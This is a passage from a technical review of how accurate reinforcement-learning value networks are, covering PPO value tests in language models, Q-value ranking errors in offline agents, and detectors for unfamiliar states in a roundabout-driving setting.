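Rollouts from a chosen state require a simulator that can start there. This is easy with a language model, because the state is the text so far and the model can continue any partial text. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2025) used such rollouts to test the value networks that PPO trains alongside a language model. The model solved maths problems and received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise, so the true value of a partial solution is the probability that the model will go on to answer correctly.

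The researchers estimated this probability with 256 rollouts from each reasoning step, and counted a prediction as correct if it was within 0.05 of that estimate. For their largest model, on competition problems, the value network's accuracy started low and rose to about 65 per cent. Even a perfect network would score below 100 per cent by this strict standard, because when the true probability is 0.5, chance alone moves the average of 256 rollouts by more than 0.05 in over a tenth of cases.

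They also generated five possible next steps from the same partial solution and checked whether the network gave the best one the highest value. For most of training, it did so about one time in five, the rate expected by chance.

The networks had seemed well trained by a common measure, *explained variance*, which is the share of the variation in true values that the predictions account for. Theirs was between 0.7 and 0.9. A network can score this well without being able to rank the next steps. Suppose the five steps for an easy problem have true values of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1, and those for a hard problem have values of 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. If the network outputs 0.8 for every step of the easy problem and 0.2 for every step of the hard one, its explained variance is 0.82. The value networks that Chen and colleagues tested behaved in much the same way.

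The value network's errors grew as the solutions progressed. Kazemnejad and colleagues suggest that early steps resemble the training data, so the network can rely on memorisation, while later steps are more varied. They did not test this by comparing steps more and less similar to the training data. The errors could also grow without any memorisation, because the outcome becomes more certain as a solution progresses. A network that always outputs 0.5 is off by at most 0.1 when the true values lie between 0.4 and 0.6, but by almost 0.5 when they are close to 0 or 1.

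In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested whether a value network's predictions rise when a solution gets better and fall when it gets worse. In one example, a false claim about the solutions of an equation lowered the chance of success by 0.992, while the network's prediction rose by 0.036. In a larger test, they took 64 training problems with eight solutions each and ran 128 rollouts from each of nine points in every solution. They then counted how often the network's prediction and the value estimated from rollouts moved in the same direction between neighbouring points. For the standard PPO network, this agreement fell from 50.34 per cent early in training to 45.91 per cent at the end. Guessing would give 50 per cent. The problems came from the training set, so the network can't have failed because they were new.

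The fall is harder to interpret because the two figures cover different sets of changes. The count includes only pairs of points where the rollouts showed some change, and the share of such pairs dropped from 68 to 49 per cent during training. Many of the measured changes may also be noise. Near a value of 0.5, two averages of 128 rollouts typically differ by about 0.06 by chance. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison using only changes larger than their estimated standard error.

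The proposed value network makes each prediction by adding up contributions from every word or word fragment so far. With the same language model and loss function, it agreed with the rollouts 52.7 per cent of the time, against 50.7 per cent for the standard design. Without the noisiest changes, the figures were 53.9 and 51.1 per cent. The new design was better but still close to guessing. On test problems, its errors were smaller than the standard network's at every point measured, though they also grew towards the end.

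Wang and colleagues calculated the uncertainty of the gains during training by resampling whole solutions, keeping the nine points of each one together. A roundabout test should likewise resample whole drives, because the errors of states from the same drive are related.

Both papers study PPO value networks in language models, not Q-learning. These networks do not choose the next word, and they learn from the final result instead of a bootstrapped target. Values can evidently be poor without bootstrapping or a maximum over actions, but the accuracy figures don't apply to Q-networks.

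### When a wrong value changes the action

A large value error may not affect a greedy agent at all, while a small one can make it choose the wrong action. Here are the true values of two actions in a mixed state and two possible sets of predictions:

| | Brake | Accelerate | Greedy choice |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| True value | 2.5 | 2.3 | Brake |
| Both predictions too high by 2 | 4.5 | 4.3 | Brake |
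| Small, uneven errors | 2.4 | 2.45 | Accelerate |

In the last row, no prediction is off by more than 0.15, but the agent makes the worse choice. The predicted ranking reverses when the errors favour the worse action by more than the true difference between the two actions' values. Here that difference is 0.2, and the errors of −0.1 and +0.15 favour accelerating by 0.25.

Van Hasselt and colleagues point out that overestimates in practice differ between states and actions, and that bootstrapping spreads them. In two Atari games where a standard deep Q-network's values became extremely high, its scores fell when the overestimates began.

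*Randomized Ensembled Double Q-Learning* (2021) reports both the average bias and how much it varies, and argues that a nearly uniform bias can be better than an uneven one with a small average. It measures the variation over all the state-action pairs the agent visits, but only variation between actions in the same state affects which action the agent chooses. If a network overestimates the value of every action by 1 in one state and by 3 in another, its bias varies a lot, but it still chooses correctly in both states.

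To test the ranking of actions in mixed traffic, researchers would run rollouts that start with each possible action and then follow the policy. For 100 mixed states with five actions each, running 100 twelve-step rollouts per action would take 600,000 simulator steps, less than a sixth of the number in the successful roundabout recordings.

### Good agents with poor values

Some offline agents perform well even though their Q-functions rank actions badly. Fu, Wu and Boulet (2022), in *A Closer Look at Offline RL Agents*, compared four offline methods, including CQL and IQL, on nine datasets from simulated robots. They argue that squared error is a poor way to judge pessimistic values, so they tested rankings instead. At each test state, they sampled actions from all four agents, added noise, and ranked the actions by each agent's Q-function. They compared these rankings with those of a nearly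 optimal agent trained in the simulator.

The rank correlations were all between −0.06 and 0.16, so the learned rankings had little in common with the reference. CQL gave its highest value to the reference's best action in only 1 to 5 per cent of cases. In several environments, the agent with the highest score had a correlation close to zero.

A weakness of this comparison is that it judges values against another policy. A Q-function can correctly predict the returns of its own, weaker policy and still rank actions differently from a nearly optimal agent. The reference values are also a network's estimates, not returns from rollouts. Even if the rankings were poor, the agents could still have acted well. Offline methods often keep the policy close to the recorded actions, so it never has to choose among all the actions that the Q-function ranks badly.

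To examine what the networks represent, Fu and colleagues also trained linear models to predict various quantities from the last layer of features. The best-performing agent's features never gave the most accurate predictions of the reward or the next state. The features of its policy network gave the most accurate predictions of the best action in five environments.

In a direct comparison of the policies, the agent with the highest score did not always make the safest choices. On one HalfCheetah dataset, the highest-scoring agent chose the best available action in 41 per cent of states and the worst in 33 per cent. In Walker2d, where a bad action can make the robot fall and end the episode, this kind of behaviour lowered scores.

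Park, Frans and colleagues (2024) point out in *Is Value Learning Really the Main Bottleneck in Offline RL?* that these robot tasks are relatively simple, and that the comparison leaves out how well policies work in new states. They tested a wider range of tasks and found that the method for turning values into a policy often mattered more than the method for learning the values. On one walking task, a policy trained by weighted copying of recorded actions scored 99 on average, whereas one trained to seek high Q-values while staying close to those actions scored 191. Both policies used the same IQL value functions, so errors in the values can't account for the difference.

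Park and colleagues then measured how far the policy's actions were from an expert's in three sets of states: the training data, held-out data of the same kind, and the states the agent reached when it acted. After offline training with IQL, they let agents on six tasks continue learning from new experience. In many of the tasks, accuracy improved in the states the agents reached but stayed flat on the training and held-out data. Accuracy in the states the agents reached was the best predictor of performance. They conclude that offline agents often already act well in familiar states and are held back mainly by how their policies generalise.

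This fits the result that behaviour cloning, which has no value function, crashes about as often as PPO on the roundabout. But the states an agent visits change as it learns. If it learns to stay in easier states, its actions become more accurate on average even if they haven't improved in any particular state. Testing every version of the agent on the same fixed states would separate the effect of visiting easier states from that of choosing better actions. The distance from an expert's action can also be misleading when several actions are equally good.

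Another of their experiments suggests that learned values can still be useful in the states an agent reaches. They kept the Q-function fixed and, during the test, shifted each of the policy's actions a little in the direction that raised the Q-value:

new action = action + β × (slope of Q with respect to the action).

The constant β sets the size of the shift. The shift improved performance on many of the eight tasks, often by a lot, so the Q-function must have contained useful information about which nearby actions were better, at least in some of the states the agents reached.

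## Recognising unseen states from values and uncertainty

In a simulator, rollouts can expose a wrong value, but a car on a real road gets only one attempt at each situation. If the value network signalled that a state was unfamiliar, the car could slow down or hand control to a human.

Q-learning trains the network to predict return, not to indicate whether a state is familiar, and return can be low in familiar states and high in unfamiliar ones. For example, the recordings might include a tight squeeze between two cars, which has a low value, but no empty roundabout, which would be easy to drive through and so have a high value. Similar values in familiar and mixed traffic would therefore be correct if the returns were similar too.

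### A threshold on the value

The simplest detector raises an alarm whenever the predicted value falls below a threshold. Suppose the values average 3.5 in familiar states and 3.0 in unseen ones, and both follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 0.5. The two distributions overlap, so every threshold either misses many unseen states or raises many *false alarms*, which are alarms in familiar states:

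| Alarm below | Unseen states caught | Familiar states that raise an alarm |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 2.5 | 16% | 2% |
| 3.0 | 50% | 16% |
| 3.5 | 84% | 50% |

False alarms are a bigger problem when unseen states are rare. If one state in 1,000 is unseen, a threshold of 3.0 produces more than 300 false alarms for every unseen state it catches.

The *AUROC* is a common summary of a detector's performance across all thresholds. It is the area under the curve that plots the share of unseen states caught against the share of familiar states wrongly flagged. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen unseen state looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen familiar one. A perfect detector scores 1 and guessing scores 0.5. A score below 0.5 means familiar states tend to look more suspicious. In this example the AUROC is 0.76.

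If both groups had the same average and the same spread, the AUROC would be 0.5. If only the averages were equal, detection could still be possible. Suppose the network predicts roughly the average value in every unseen state, so that these predictions are centred on 3.5 with a standard deviation of only 0.1. An alarm for low values would still do no better than guessing, but an alarm for values close to 3.5 would have an AUROC of about 0.87. To use that alarm, researchers would have to know beforehand that the network behaves this way.

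### Taking over from another agent

Values did drop in unfamiliar states in *Can Agents Run Relay Race with Strangers?* (Lan, Zhang and Hsieh, 2023). One trained agent controlled a simulated robot, then a separately trained agent took over and had to keep going for 500 steps without falling. The handover states came from runs with high returns, so it was possible to stay upright from them.

On Humanoid, soft actor-critic (SAC) agents fell 38 per cent of the time when they took over from a state another SAC agent had reached, but less than 1 per cent of the time when they continued from their own states. Each agent had learned its own way of holding the robot's upper body, and the states that different agents visited hardly overlapped.

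These are the SAC agents' average Q-values, with their spread, for handovers from other SAC agents:

| Robot | The agent's own states | Handovers it survived | Handovers it failed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Humanoid | 590 ± 21 | 305 ± 182 | 103 ± 136 |
| Walker2d | 522 ± 73 | 394 ± 112 | 298 ± 135 |
| Hopper | 363 ± 20 | 355 ± 29 | 337 ± 47 |

On all three robots, the agent's values were lower in states reached by other agents than in its own, and lowest in states from which it later failed. The same order held when the other agents had trained with different methods, but the distributions overlap. If the spreads are standard deviations over states and the values are normally distributed, the AUROC for telling failures from successes would be about 0.81 on Humanoid and only 0.63 on Hopper.

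When the agents survived a Humanoid handover, they earned 2,733 over the next 500 steps, close to their usual 2,828, even though the predicted value was about half its usual level. The value may have been low because the agents lost reward in the first few steps, which discounting weights most heavily, while they corrected the robot's posture. Otherwise, the network underestimated these states, and its error happened to be useful as a warning.

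Lan and colleagues also used this signal in training. They restarted agents from states the agents had visited in earlier runs, picking the state with the lowest Q-value out of five candidates. On Humanoid, the failure rate after SAC handovers was 5.8 per cent with this method, compared with 19.7 per cent when they picked the restart state at random. The method of picking mattered little on Hopper, where the values barely differ between familiar and unfamiliar states.

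Value networks therefore don't always give unseen states values similar to those of seen states. But the conditions here were different from those on the roundabout. SAC agents collect their own data, and they had presumably fallen many times during training, so their networks could learn that unstable poses have low values. CQL probably learned only from successful drives. An unfamiliar agent's posture also changes many measurements at once, whereas mixed traffic rearranges familiar entries in a short list.

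The relay results therefore fit the idea that CQL's values stayed high because its data contained no failures. But experience of failure doesn't always prevent overestimation. The Amidar agent that Witty and colleagues tested had also collected its own data, and it still overestimated unfamiliar states.

### One strange observation

Some networks react strongly to very small departures from their training data. In *Investigating Memory in Model-Free RL with POPGym Arcade*, Wang, He and colleagues (2026) studied agents with a memory, a summary of past observations carried from step to step. They recorded runs of trained agents in simple video games, added noise to a single past image, and examined the Q-values later in the run. The noise changed the relative values of the actions and could change the greedy action. Because it remained in the agent's memory, it could affect decisions long afterwards.

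Shuffling the first few observations of a run had similar effects. This is a kind of new combination, since each observation was normal by itself and only the order was unfamiliar, and here the values did change.

This kind of response is hard to use as an alarm. Wang and colleagues subtracted the average over all actions from each Q-value, so their measure captures differences between actions, not the overall level. Suppose two actions have values of 3.6 and 3.4, and a strange observation changes them to 3.4 and 3.6. The greedy action switches, but the average is still 3.5, so a plot of average values like the one for CQL would not show the change. The researchers could see it because they had the undisturbed run for comparison, which a deployed agent would not have.

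### Disagreement between networks

A detector can flag a state as unseen when its value is uncertain, rather than when its value is low. The usual method is to train an *ensemble*, a group of networks that differ in their starting weights or in the part of the data they are trained on. Each network predicts the state's value, and the standard deviation of the predictions is used as the uncertainty. Training pushes the networks towards the same values only in recorded states, so their predictions should differ more in unseen ones.

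Here are three networks and three states:

| State | Network 1 | Network 2 | Network 3 | Standard deviation | True value |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Familiar | 4.1 | 4.0 | 3.9 | 0.08 | 4.0 |
| Unseen, networks disagree | 5.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 | 1.63 | 1.0 |
| Unseen, networks agree | 3.6 | 3.5 | 3.4 | 0.08 | 1.0 |

A threshold of 0.5 would flag the first unseen state but miss the second, where all three networks are wrong by about 2.5. Their outputs could be this similar if they all predict the average of the same training data. In an ensemble trained only on successful drives, all ten networks could also learn the same flat function.

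*Dropout* is an alternative that takes less computation because it needs only one network. It switches off a random set of the network's units, makes a prediction, and repeats this many times with different sets. The spread of the predictions is again the measure of uncertainty.

Both methods aim to measure *epistemic* uncertainty, which comes from a lack of data, rather than the randomness of the outcome. If an action leads to a reward of 0 or 10 with equal probability, well-trained networks should all predict the average, 5, even though the reward is random.

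*Uncertainty-Based Out-of-Distribution Classification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Sedlmeier, Gabor and colleagues, 2020) presents UBOOD, a detector based on this idea. UBOOD flags a state as unseen when its uncertainty is more than one standard deviation above the training average. If the training uncertainties follow a normal distribution, it will wrongly flag about 16 per cent of familiar states.

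They tested it on a small grid with two rooms, where they gradually moved the starting and goal positions, and on LunarLander, a simulated spacecraft, where they moved the landing pad. Their measure was the *F1 score*, which combines precision P (the share of alarms that are right) and recall R (the share of unseen states caught):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R).

| Method | Grid | LunarLander |
|---|---:|---:|
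| Ensembles | 0.674 to 0.958 | up to 0.903 |
| Dropout | 0.020 to 0.738 | 0.280 to 0.484 |

The ensembles did better as the changes grew larger, and their uncertainty rose as the agent's return fell. Dropout showed no such pattern, and its uncertainty dropped sharply between two of the grid layouts even though the return got worse.

The lowest ensemble F1 score, 0.674, is only slightly above what a detector would get by labelling every state unseen. If half the test states are unseen, that detector has a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 score of 0.667. The way the test states were labelled partly explains the low ensemble score. It came from the mildest change, which moved the starting and goal ranges by one column each. About 64 per cent of the resulting pairs of starting and goal columns also occur in training, but all states from the changed setting were labelled unseen.

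The highest grid score came from a layout where the goal was always in a column that had never contained one. That is a new element rather than a new combination, so the result may not carry over to mixed traffic. The ensemble's ten outputs also shared all their earlier layers. If those layers produced almost the same features for mixed traffic as for four cars, all ten outputs would give both almost the same values and would agree with each other.

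### When familiar states look more uncertain

Ensembles did much worse in *How to Enable Uncertainty Estimation in Proximal Policy Optimization* (Bykovets, Metz and colleagues, 2022). The study trained PPO agents on four simulated robots and four Atari games. For unfamiliar states, the researchers changed the robots' physics, for example by altering gravity or friction, and used recordings of game levels that the agents had never reached. They compared ensembles and dropout with *Masksembles*, a method that switches off units in a few fixed patterns and so produces a small set of overlapping networks. These are some of the AUROCs for disagreement about values:

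| Task | Masksembles | Dropout | Ensemble |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Ant | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.17 |
| HalfCheetah | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.74 |
| Walker2d | 0.76 | 0.40 | 0.97 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Space Invaders | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.49 |

On Ant, a four-legged robot, the ensemble was usually more uncertain about familiar states than about unfamiliar ones. The ensemble's score of 0.97 on Walker2d is misleading because the policy had collapsed and its normal runs barely varied, so any other state was easy to recognise as different.

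The ensembles also learned poor policies. On Ant they scored 989, compared with 5,190 for an ordinary PPO agent and 4,885 for Masksembles. Bykovets and colleagues suggest this happened because PPO has to learn from its own recent behaviour, whereas each ensemble member also learned from data the others had collected. They regard this weakness as specific to PPO. Offline methods train every network on the same fixed data, so the weakness need not apply to CQL.

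Uncertainty can also be high for reasons unrelated to novelty. The Ant robot starts each episode in the air, where its actions make little difference, and the networks' estimates differed widely for these ordinary states.

Which states count as familiar also depends on the training method. PPO learns only from data collected by its latest policy and may forget states it visited earlier, so Bykovets and colleagues count only the states near its current routes as familiar. For an offline agent, which trains on the same dataset throughout, they count all the states in the dataset.

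*Safe Domain Randomization via Uncertainty-Aware Out-of-Distribution Detection and Policy Adaptation* (2025) offers a proof that variance between value estimates will reveal any change in an environment's dynamics, because any such change shifts the correct values. But the proof treats an upper limit on the size of the shift as a lower limit. In an environment without rewards, for example, the correct values are all zero whatever the dynamics. Even if the correct values do shift, networks trained on the old dynamics may all keep predicting the old values.

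### Detectors separate from the value network

A separate model can learn what familiar states look like without predicting returns. But a dataset contains only familiar states, so the model has no examples of unfamiliar ones.

Kobanda, Radji and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Projective Quasimetric Planning*, generate the missing examples. They take two recorded states, s₁ and s₂, and either mix them or continue the line between them beyond s₁:

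(1 − α)s₁ + αs₂  or  (1 + β)s₁ − βs₂,

where α and β are random numbers between 0 and 1. A classifier then learns to tell recorded states from generated ones. In a maze, the midpoint between two corridors often lies inside a wall. Some generated points fall in open corridors, so training puts extra weight on accepting the recorded states.

The classifier's maps followed the walls closely in simple mazes. The classifier also kept the landmarks used for route planning inside the maze. Without it, many landmarks drifted outside, and planned routes could pass through places that don't exist.

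The same method would not produce mixed traffic such as (1, 1, 0, 0), where 1 is a car and 0 is a bicycle, because mixing or extending the recorded states keeps all four numbers equal. Researchers could instead generate examples by swapping individual vehicles, but only if they had already thought of combining cars and bicycles.

*Beyond Penalization* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) detects unseen actions with diffusion models and needs no generated examples. The detector adds noise to an action, and a model trained on the recorded actions tries to remove it. If the restored action is far from the original, the detector treats the original as unseen. In a simple task on a line, this method separated recorded from unseen actions well, while ensembles and dropout did not. However, the versions of ensembles and dropout tested predicted the next state rather than the value.

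The method mainly targets unseen actions, but it also uses a second diffusion model to recognise unseen states, which helps it judge where an unseen action would lead. If the predicted next state looks unfamiliar, or has a lower value than the state the best recorded action would lead to, training lowers the action's value. Otherwise, training raises the value towards a more optimistic target. This selective treatment added little in the robot tasks, where the average score was 93.2, compared with about 91.6 when training penalised all unseen actions alike.

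The state model could in principle also check the traffic while the agent drives. If it had learned that all vehicles have the same type, it would restore (1, 1, 0, 0) to something like (1, 1, 1, 1), and the large difference would raise an alarm. However, Duan and colleagues favour diffusion models because they can produce new combinations. A model that can do this might restore mixed traffic accurately and raise no alarm.

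### Testing detectors fairly

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) compared eight detectors on a deep Q-network that lands the LunarLander spacecraft. None of the detectors used the network's Q-values. Several detectors recognised disturbed observations easily, but delayed observations and changes in the effects of actions were difficult to recognise.

A detector's score can drift during an episode even without a fault. If a fault begins a third of the way through and scores always rise towards the end, the detector will seem to have detected the fault. The benchmark therefore compares each score with the score at the same step of a matching run without the fault. This correction lowered one detector's AUROC from 0.90 to 0.54.

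In *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026), the same group later tested 15 detectors on six tasks. Eight of the detectors appeared to detect faults in completely normal runs when the comparison ignored the time step. Comparisons of values also need to account for the time step, because values may fall towards the end of every roundabout drive.

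The best detector in the larger test had an AUROC of 0.958. It predicts each next state from the current state and action, makes a similar prediction backwards in time, and compares how well the two fit. The forward prediction alone worked about as well, and Mittag and colleagues recommend this simpler version. Both versions average their scores over the last 20 steps, which is longer than a whole roundabout recording. They could also miss mixed traffic if each car and bicycle moved as predictably as before.

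A much simpler detector might catch it. One of those in the benchmark, the *Mahalanobis* detector, measures how far a state x lies from the average state μ, relative to how much the training data varies in that direction:

score = (x − μ)ᵀ (Σ + λI)⁻¹ (x − μ).

Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how the entries vary together, I is the identity matrix, and λ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. In an example with only the four vehicle types, where all-car and all-bicycle traffic are equally common, the average is (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and the types always change together. With λ = 0.01, both kinds of familiar traffic score 0.99, while a mix of two cars and two bicycles scores 100.

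Real observations also contain positions and speeds, and sometimes show only some of the vehicles, so the separation would be less clear. But mixed traffic may be easy to recognise from the observations even if CQL's values do not indicate it. Detecting mixed traffic would still not supply the correct value, so the agent would need another way to choose a safe action.
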